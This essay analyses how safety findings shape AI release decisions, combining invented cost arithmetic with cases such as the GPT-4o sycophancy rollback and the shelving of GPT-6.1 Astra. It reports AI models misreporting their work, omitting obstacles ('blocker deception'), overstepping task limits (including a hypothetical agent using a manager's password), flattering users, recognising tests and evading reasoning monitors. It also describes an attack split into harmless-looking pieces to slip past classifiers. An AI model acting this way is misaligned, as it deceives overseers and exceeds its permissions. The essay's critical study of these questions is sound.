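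Suppose the filter costs 5 units and halves the expected harm after an alarm from 64 to 32, for a total cost of 37. If retraining would delay the launch at a cost of 80, the company chooses the filter and launches with half the expected harm remaining. If the delay costs only 20, it retrains the model and removes the fault. The filter is better than launching with no repair, and the company can truthfully report that it acted on the finding, but the launch date has determined which repair it makes.

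### Reports that come after the launch

Before a result can influence a release decision, someone has to write it up and someone else has to read it. This work can also be left unfinished until after the launch. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, a document much like a system card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that there was still no card a week later. OpenAI had also published its Deep Research system card weeks late that year.

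Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, promised a detailed technical report, but only once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report appeared in late June. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, and Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) noted critics' view that the missing card appeared to violate pledges the company made in 2023.

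If Google's account is correct, the company finished its testing in time and was late only in publishing the results, so its leaders may have had everything they needed to make the decision. But outsiders could not check that account while the model card was missing. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* objected that they could not even tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations. An outside expert who spotted a weak test in April would have been too late to influence the initial release, because people were already using the model.

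Delay does more damage when the decision-makers are waiting for the report. People compiling results from different teams may notice that two tests disagree or that nobody ran a third. If they notice this after the launch, the company has released the model on incomplete evidence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's April 2025 framework update provides for reports that inform the deployment decision and that the company then plans to publish with each launch. Under such a rule, the internal version has to exist before the decision, even if the public version comes later.

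### The case for working in parallel

A company has strong reasons to do some launch preparation while testing is still under way, because finishing all the tests first would have serious drawbacks.

One reason to run review alongside launch preparation is that early results are useful even when they are incomplete. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment to inform its plans for training, launch and risk reduction. Heron's developers could correct its cheating within days because reviewers noticed it in week −14, before the model was finished. Launch preparation can also help the testers, since engineers building the real product can show them which tools the model will have and which filters will surround it.

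A company that always waits also loses something on every model, including the sound ones. In the invented example, the test is worth 5.5 units per model. If the company loses 6 units each time it postpones all launch preparation until the test is over, it loses more by waiting than it gains from the test. Some of that loss falls on the public, because patients, programmers and scientists wait longer for a better tool, and network defenders wait longer for help in finding their own weaknesses. If a less careful competitor launches first, the delay may not reduce the total risk.

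The last argument is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. In the example, the test misses one faulty model in five, and repeating it may not help if it doesn't cover the fault. Millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users noticed how much it flattered them. OpenAI also uses its experience with deployed models, including monitoring after release, to assess risks.

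OpenAI calls its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from each one "iterative deployment". The practice drew criticism after Robinson resigned. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson considered OpenAI's approach to safety reactive because it focused on fixing problems after they emerged. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that it had been a massive success. Roon argued that if the world has now learned that making much more powerful models is too dangerous, it learned this through iterative deployment.

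The two disagree less than this suggests. In his original remarks, which thezvi also quotes, Brundage accepted that developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn without it. He objected to shipping a model with flaws the company already knows about when this speeds up the release but not the learning. He then told roon that people use the term in many ways and that he regretted only the part about "giving license to sloppiness". Heron's company would learn little about the hospital attack by launching, because the tester has already shown that the attack works. Real use is also a poor way to learn about harms that nobody can undo. The argument from experience therefore supports releasing a model whose remaining faults are unknown and probably limited, but offers little support for launching one with an open finding of serious danger.

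### Keeping a gate at the end

Most of the benefits of parallel work do not depend on promising a launch date. Heron's company could test during training, then build the product and train its support staff while red teaming continues. It would wait for the results before deciding whether to release the model, and announce a date only after the model had passed.

Suppose that this preparation raises the cost of delay from 20 to 40, because some staff and computers would stand idle if the launch slipped. An alarm still blocks the release, since 64 is more than 40, but the test is now worth 0.125 × (64 − 40) = 3 units, compared with 5.5 if the company had prepared nothing. The company is still better off overall, because it avoids the 6 units it would lose by postponing all its preparation.

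The gate has to cover the version that customers will get. If the company changes the model or adds a filter after a finding, the earlier results no longer describe what it is about to release. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under risk management standards, developers should assess the risk again after each such change. If the risk is still unacceptable, regulatory guidance and independent research call for further measures, a halt to deployment or the recall of a model already on the market. The gate therefore has to come early enough to leave time before launch for at least one repair and another round of tests.

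A final gate also has drawbacks. In the example, 36% of alarms are false, so the gate would sometimes hold back a sound model. Testers can rule out many of these false alarms with a second test, but only if they have time. The gate also does not catch faults that the first test misses. A restricted release can help with those faults if the company treats the move to general release as another decision and does not promise a date for it in advance.

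The problem is harder if the company announces a date anyway. Suppose that delay would again mean a loss of 80, and an alarm arrives. If the leaders can waive the gate, they will launch, as they would have without it, because the expected harm of 64 is less than the loss from delay. If they cannot waive it, they must lose 80 to avoid an expected harm of 64. Over many models, a binding gate would then leave the company worse off by an average of 2 units per model than launching every time.

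This apparent argument against binding gates assumes that the company would still announce dates early. Leaders who know they cannot waive the gate have a reason to keep the cost of delay low. They can tell customers that the model will ship when it is ready, write contracts that allow for postponement, and keep an older tested version in reserve. If the gate is easy to waive, they have less reason to take these precautions, and delay may already cost 80 by the time an alarm comes.

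## Releases that went ahead despite warnings, and how far they could be undone

Companies rarely publish the warnings that their leaders set aside. Outsiders learn about such cases mostly from leaks, former directors and court testimony. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an exception, because the company described how it weighed its testers' doubts and launched anyway.

### Google's Bard

In March 2023, Google asked employees to try its chatbot Bard shortly before opening it to the public. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Others wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and answers about scuba diving that would probably cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg reported these comments from screenshots of an internal discussion, in an article carried by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*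 (2023). A month earlier, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and added, "please do not launch". Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many of them agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

Google also had a formal warning from a team of reviewers, who assessed Bard's risks and found that it was not ready. Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on AI governance, reportedly overruled them in March, and Google launched Bard as a preview soon afterwards. According to 9to5Google, Gennai said the decision was not hers alone.

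Competition seems to have been the main reason for the hurry. Employees told Bloomberg that Google had been cautious about putting this kind of AI into its main products (*Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say*, The Star, 2023). Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red" to speed up their own AI work, according to Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*.

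The reviewers also had little power to insist. According to Futurism, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside a few sensitive areas such as biometrics. An unnamed former employee later said in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* that reviewers could ask for tests but product teams could refuse. If these accounts are right, Bard could launch without the reviewers' approval.

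Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. It kept Bard available with a notice that the chatbot might give inaccurate information. A notice is one of the weakest protections, but every chatbot of the time made things up, and Google's leaders may have thought this tolerable in a preview that carried a warning.

The evidence for this case is good, but it comes mainly from one Bloomberg report. Bloomberg had 18 sources as well as the screenshots, while other outlets mostly repeat its report without confirming it independently. Something similar had happened at Microsoft, where ethicists and other employees wrote, about ten months before the warnings at Google, that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to a press report reposted by Communications Today. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February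 2023, about six weeks before Bard.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021, according to Microsoft's (2023) response to the British government's AI safety summit. Once a model reached agreed levels of capability, the board was supposed to review it before its first release or before a company built it into a product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through this process.

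In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge or the board's approval. The New Yorker described the test in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it.

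Microsoft began the test before the safety board had finished its work, so it did not have to overrule any finding from the board. It is unclear why Microsoft went ahead. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it, and these claims are hard to reconcile. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests and later confirmed that it had.

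Users in India may also have warned Microsoft. In February 2023 the Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have seen similarly disturbing behaviour months earlier. It is uncertain which model they were using. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on earlier models.

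OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working.

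More evidence emerged in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that the company routinely left directors uninformed about major developments. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a different model from the one in India. According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared this model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". AI Directory, a minor site, adds that she sent the model through the board anyway. If so, the model went through the board because she checked what she had been told.

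Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the Indian test carried little risk in itself but mattered as a precedent, according to AIChief, another minor site. Her concern was reasonable, because a company that skips its review of a fairly harmless model has no practice in holding back a dangerous one. The test also added to the directors' distrust of Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

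The test itself is the best-established part of the story, because Microsoft confirmed it. The evidence about who knew of it, and about what Altman told whom, is weaker. Toner helped to dismiss him, and Murati now runs another AI company, though both risked a perjury charge if they lied in court. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened at the safety board.

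### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways:

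- Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, for example about suicide.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

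None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the review. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

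The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

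Users' response was a poor guide to whether the model was ready, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win their approval. For this update, the company had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals it uses to score answers during reinforcement learning. Such ratings can favour answers that agree with the user. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test, which OpenAI took as evidence that the model was ready, also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

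A good trial result can be evidence that an update is sycophantic. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 updates are badly sycophantic. Because people enjoy flattery, 90% of the sycophantic updates do well in user trials, compared with 60% of the others. Expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the others, whatever the trial result.

| What the company knows | Sycophantic updates | Other updates | Chance that the update is sycophantic |
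|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The trial went well | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| Testers are uneasy | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Testers are uneasy and the trial went well | 27 | 57 | 32% |

If users prefer the flattering version of a model, their satisfaction is evidence of sycophancy and doesn't offset testers' unease. In this example, which uses invented figures, happy users raise the chance that the model is sycophantic from 24% to 32%. The trial may still be a good way to find out whether a model is slow or confusing.

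A delay would probably have done OpenAI little harm. Its users already had a working version of GPT-4o, and the company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. So a promised launch date doesn't seem to explain this decision, though it might for a new product. OpenAI gave more weight to figures than to impressions, but the figures did not measure the fault.

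The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Critics included Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, who warned that training models to please people, especially at the expense of honesty, can lead to dangerous behaviour, VentureBeat reports.

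OpenAI had no obvious need to reveal its testers' doubts, which makes that part of its account more credible. But it doesn't explain who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy or how strongly they objected. Its statement that it "didn't catch this before launch" is also somewhat inconsistent with its account that some testers had noticed something was off and that the company considered their view before going ahead.

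### What became of OpenAI's promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only indirectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its review and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

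The promise meets some of the conditions a finding needs to hold against leaders who want to launch, because it names the problems in advance and requires approval. However, OpenAI did not specify who gives the approval, whether that person reports to someone who wants the launch, or whether anyone must record an override. It also did not specify how much unease among testers is enough to stop an update, and testers will feel slightly uneasy about many good ones.

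OpenAI seems to have since given more weight to how its models behave. By 2026, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. But neither case closely matches the promise, which also covered subtle personality faults in routine updates. Better evidence would be a ChatGPT update that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked it, even though users liked it. No such case seems to be public, though OpenAI may have dropped an update without announcing it.

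### Correcting a hosted model

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within days because ChatGPT is a hosted service, meaning the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Once the company restored the old version, all ChatGPT users had it again, including those who had never noticed a problem.

OpenAI made two corrections that weekend. Changing the system prompt took a single night but left in place the model that had learned to flatter. Replacing the model removed the cause, but took longer because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

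A rollback needs an earlier version that is good enough to restore. OpenAI had one when it rolled back the April update, and it had also kept an older version in reserve when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. Google had no earlier public version of Bard in March 2023, so it could only have repaired the chatbot or withdrawn it. Rolling back also removes any improvements in the new version. The April update was meant to improve how the model used memory and fresher data, and users lost those changes.

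If a company cannot or does not want to replace the model, it can narrow access. In week 3, after Heron's general release, the company might discover the hospital attack and let only network defenders whose identities it has checked use the model's hacking abilities. This can work quickly, but honest users outside the group lose a useful tool, and an attacker might still get in with a stolen account.

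The company can also add a classifier that recognises and blocks the attack, which leaves Heron's other abilities available to everyone. But the tester carried out the hospital attack by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and another attacker could split it differently. A classifier that catches more of these variations is also likely to block more legitimate security work. With either correction, the model keeps the dangerous ability, so the company has to go on guarding it.

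All these measures depend on someone noticing the fault. Sycophancy was fairly easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people, many of whom had no reason to hide it. Someone using Heron to attack hospitals would try not to be noticed, so the few days OpenAI needed in April 2025 are closer to a best case than a typical one.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

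Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on a powerful enough computer, and the developer has no control over these copies. After the GPT-4o rollback, the commentator Paul Roetzer said that with an open model "you can't roll these things back", according to Marketing AI Institute.

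| Correction | If Heron runs only on the company's computers | If the company has published Heron's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Every user gets it | Only those who choose to switch get it |
| Add a classifier | Every request passes through it | Users can run the model without it |
| Close an account | The user loses access | The user keeps the files |
| Retrain the model | The company replaces the old version | The old version still works |

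The developer can delete its official copy and ask other websites to delete theirs, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't remove files that people have already saved. It can also forbid harmful uses in the licence, but this is unlikely to deter someone who intends to attack a hospital. Users can train the model further to stop it refusing harmful requests, then share the altered version.

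This makes a safety finding before release more important. In the earlier invented example, an alarm meant a 64% chance of a fault that would do 100 units of harm. Suppose a company could notice the fault after launching a hosted model and roll it back in time to prevent 80% of the harm. The expected harm of launching after the alarm would then be 0.64 × 20 = 12.8 units. If a delay is as bad as 20 units of harm, the company is better off launching and watching closely. If it were publishing the weights instead, and could not prevent any of the harm afterwards, the same alarm would justify waiting, because the expected harm would still be 64 units.

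The calculation for the hosted model works only if the harm builds up slowly. If criminals could do most of the damage on the first day, a rollback on the fourth day would prevent little of it, and the company should treat the hosted release almost as cautiously as the published one.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it closely, and people who rely on it don't have to worry that its developer will alter or withdraw it. The developer can't keep the power to recall the model without losing some of these benefits, because they come from giving up control. It can reduce the risk by first offering the model as a hosted service, watching for faults, and publishing the weights some months later. This is more likely to reveal problems that show up in ordinary use than an attack that only a skilled criminal would look for.

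### What a correction cannot repair

Restoring an old version of a model changes only its future answers. If someone resigned from a job or broke off a friendship on GPT-4o's advice during the last weekend of April 2025, the rollback did not undo that decision. OpenAI may not have known who these people were, because a conversation rarely shows what a person did afterwards.

Anyone who has obtained dangerous information also keeps it. If Heron has already written a working attack, the attacker can keep using the code after the company closes the account. The company can warn hospitals and help them fix the weakness, which may do more good at that stage than any change to the model.

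A launch can also set off reactions that its developer can't reverse. ChatGPT's success led Google to speed up its AI work and contributed to its rush to release Bard. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT in January 2023, Google would still have known how many people wanted such a product and had a reason to release one before its competitors.

A company also cannot obtain consent or approval retroactively. People in India took part in a test of GPT-4 without being asked, and a later review by Microsoft and OpenAI could not change that, even if it found that the model had been safe enough all along.

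## Releases that were stopped, delayed or narrowed

A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, so it has good reason to finish testing first. In July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone its first open-weight model in years, planned for the following week. He wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer.

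Altman delayed the model because the review was unfinished, and he did not report that testers had found anything dangerous. The delay was apparently his choice, since he cited no rule that required it. OpenAI published the weights in early August, so the second delay lasted about three weeks. The company probably lost little revenue, because anyone can download such a model for free. Once the weights were public, outsiders could run their own tests on the model.

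### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance, describes the model as the most capable the company had developed, with cyber abilities so advanced that Anthropic did not think a broad release would be responsible. Instead, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare for the danger before less careful developers had models with the same abilities.

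Retraining would have been a poor remedy. The skill that lets a model find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to the bank as well as to a thief, so removing it would have taken a tool away from defenders. Anthropic kept that benefit by giving the model only to selected partners. But the plan works only if the partners can repair the flaws they find before other developers catch up. It also depends on keeping everyone else from using the model. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is sharply critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

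After Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with added safeguards. According to Tech Trenches, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the February date is right, the hold had already lasted about two months when Anthropic announced it.

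No published limit on cyber ability seems to have required Anthropic to hold Mythos back from broad release. The company judged that a broad release would be irresponsible, and it could have decided otherwise. But it published a lot about a model that the public couldn't use, whereas Google had let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before publishing a model card. Anthropic's partners could also try Mythos on their own software, so it would have been hard for the company to invent the danger.

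### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI faced a similar finding in August 2026 and released its model, Astra, to far more people. This time the criterion had been public since well before the model existed. OpenAI's framework described a Critical level of cyber ability, which called for stronger safeguards but did not forbid a release.

Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of the release and withheld the strongest cyber abilities from most customers when Astra came out on 3 September. The finding might have blocked the launch if the safeguards had proved too weak, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were strong enough.

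Outsiders have more evidence about this case than about most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. But the institute did not publish a further report, on unsanctioned attacks by Astra in simulations, until 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

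A finding of dangerous ability can also help sell a model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports near the top that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the tests behind the Critical finding. A security company might want to buy the model for the same ability that worried the testers. Developers therefore have a reason to report such findings openly, but also a reason to find a way to release the model.

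On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity, as the commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI describes Sol as "our go-to model for everyday work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Within eleven weeks, a rating that had led OpenAI to delay parts of a release applied to its everyday model. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work as well as OpenAI believes, but outsiders can no longer tell from a Critical rating whether a model is likely to be held back.

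### GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two releases, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers.

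Testers had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done, according to the Journal's report as described in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was also worse at staying within the limits of a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it could continue without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

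Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a meeting room and the booking system refuses. A lazy agent gives up, while one that ignores its limits finds the building manager's password and uses it to book the room. If that agent also misreports its work, it tells the user that the booking went through normally. Misreporting makes ignoring limits more dangerous because the user has no reason to check.

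GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there was "a trade off" between staying within scope and pressing on when a task meets resistance. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult jobs may also reward it for getting around obstacles that someone put there on purpose. A filter would probably not have been enough to fix this. A classifier can often recognise a request for a computer virus, but using a password may be proper in one task and a serious breach in another.

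OpenAI chose to go back to training. It planned to look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Customers never got that version, but OpenAI kept the base model, which was the most expensive part of the work. This is why some news reports called the model cancelled and others, such as Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it delayed.

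After the GPT-4o rollback in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It did not say how much deception would be enough to block one, and Jain referred only to "an extremely high bar". OpenAI also has not made clear who made the final decision. Beaumont reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns, which suggests that the finding came from within the normal review.

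### What OpenAI released instead

Just after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched a smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI describes the model as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also published results from two safety tests, in which lower figures are better. Digital Trends reported the results in *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

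| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol behaved much better than the model it replaced, though not as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it would have replaced. OpenAI's two decisions are both consistent with a rule that an update must not behave worse than its predecessor, although the company does not seem to have announced one.

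There is a good argument for judging an update against the model it replaces. If customers switch from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, they move to a model that tries to get around far fewer warnings, and holding it back would leave them with the worse one. But this rule accepts the old model's faults as the baseline, however bad they were. It also ignores changes in ability, and a model that oversteps its limits as often as the old one can do more damage if it is better at hacking.

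OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not fully meet even this relative standard. The company released it on 17 November, 50 days after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". The fault resembles one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

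GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores only stay level, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the dangers to grow.

OpenAI may have reduced the reporting fault to a level it considers tolerable, or it may have become willing to tolerate more. Outsiders can't tell which without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI does not seem to have published. Companies normally write system cards only for models they release, though Anthropic made an exception for Mythos Preview. A short card for GPT-6.1 Astra would have let readers compare the rejected model with the one that passed.

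The finding blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, at least in its original form. It delayed OpenAI by 17 to 47 days, counting from October 31 or October 1 to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's hold on general releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches and was to last until the classifiers improved.

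This finding concerned a safeguard, so Anthropic could resolve it without retraining a model. A classifier that was good enough last year can be inadequate for a more capable model, even if it still stops the same share of harmful requests. Suppose attackers send 10,000 harmful requests and the classifier stops 99% of them, letting 100 through. If the older model produces a working attack for 1% of those, the attackers get one. If a newer model succeeds half the time, they get 50. To keep the total at one, the classifier could let only two requests through, which means stopping 99.98%.

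Several news reports confused this hold with a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. He said no incident had prompted the training delay. Johnson's article presents the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also treats the training delay as a decision about release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguish the training delay from the hold.

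The difference between the hold and the pretraining delay matters when judging whether findings can block releases. The hold followed from a test result, affected models that Anthropic could otherwise have released, and had no announced end date. The pretraining delay affected a model that did not yet exist. A reader who confuses the two might expect Anthropic to release the withheld models in January, when it planned only to begin training another model.

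Customers could still buy Anthropic's existing models. According to Tech Trenches, the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Amodei dated the hold only as "recently", so it is unclear whether it began before or after the November releases. His statement did not name the delayed models or give the standard that the classifiers had missed, so people outside Anthropic cannot work out how long the delay was or check the classifiers' results.

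### The dispute over motives

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case for distrusting these announcements. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later. The blog lists earlier warnings about dangerous AI that also came near a product launch or financing event, but concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. AI companies now launch products and raise money so often that almost any warning would fall near one of these events, so the pattern is weak evidence.

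The share sale had raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, Nolan reports. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss. But a large stock index provider was adding Anthropic at the end of that day, which obliges some funds to buy the shares, and Tech Trenches accepts that nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

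The blog also points out that Anthropic had disclosed the pretraining delay in October, listing it as a business risk in the document it filed before selling shares. The blog takes this as a sign that the company later repackaged a risk as leadership on safety. As the blog admits, the filing is also the best evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. But this evidence concerns pretraining, and the public has mainly Amodei's word for the hold on releases.

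A company that loses nothing by waiting could still announce a hold for the publicity. Suppose the announcement brings goodwill worth 10 units. Holding back a model that needs two more months of work anyway costs nothing, while holding back one that is ready to sell costs 30 units. A company that cares only about money would announce the first hold but not the second. An announcement is therefore better evidence of caution when outsiders can see what the company gave up.

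GPT-6.1 Astra passes this check fairly well. It had a planned release month, and OpenAI scrapped the model the day before its annual developer conference. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Jackson (2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects people to call the decision a publicity stunt, but replies that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. He adds that investors showed signs of reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which OpenAI would have noticed before the announcement.

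The finding was also unflattering. Announcing that a model exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, or that a classifier isn't good enough, has less obvious appeal for a company than saying its model is too good at hacking. The hacking claim advertises the model's power, so publicity is a plausible extra motive for what Anthropic said about Mythos.

OpenAI may still have had a commercial reason to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses that hand work to an agent need it to follow instructions and report honestly, so the faults that made the model unsafe also made it a worse product. The company could have held it back to protect its customers' trust, even if it cared little about wider harm. If so, the finding would still be valid, but the case would be weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model that customers loved.

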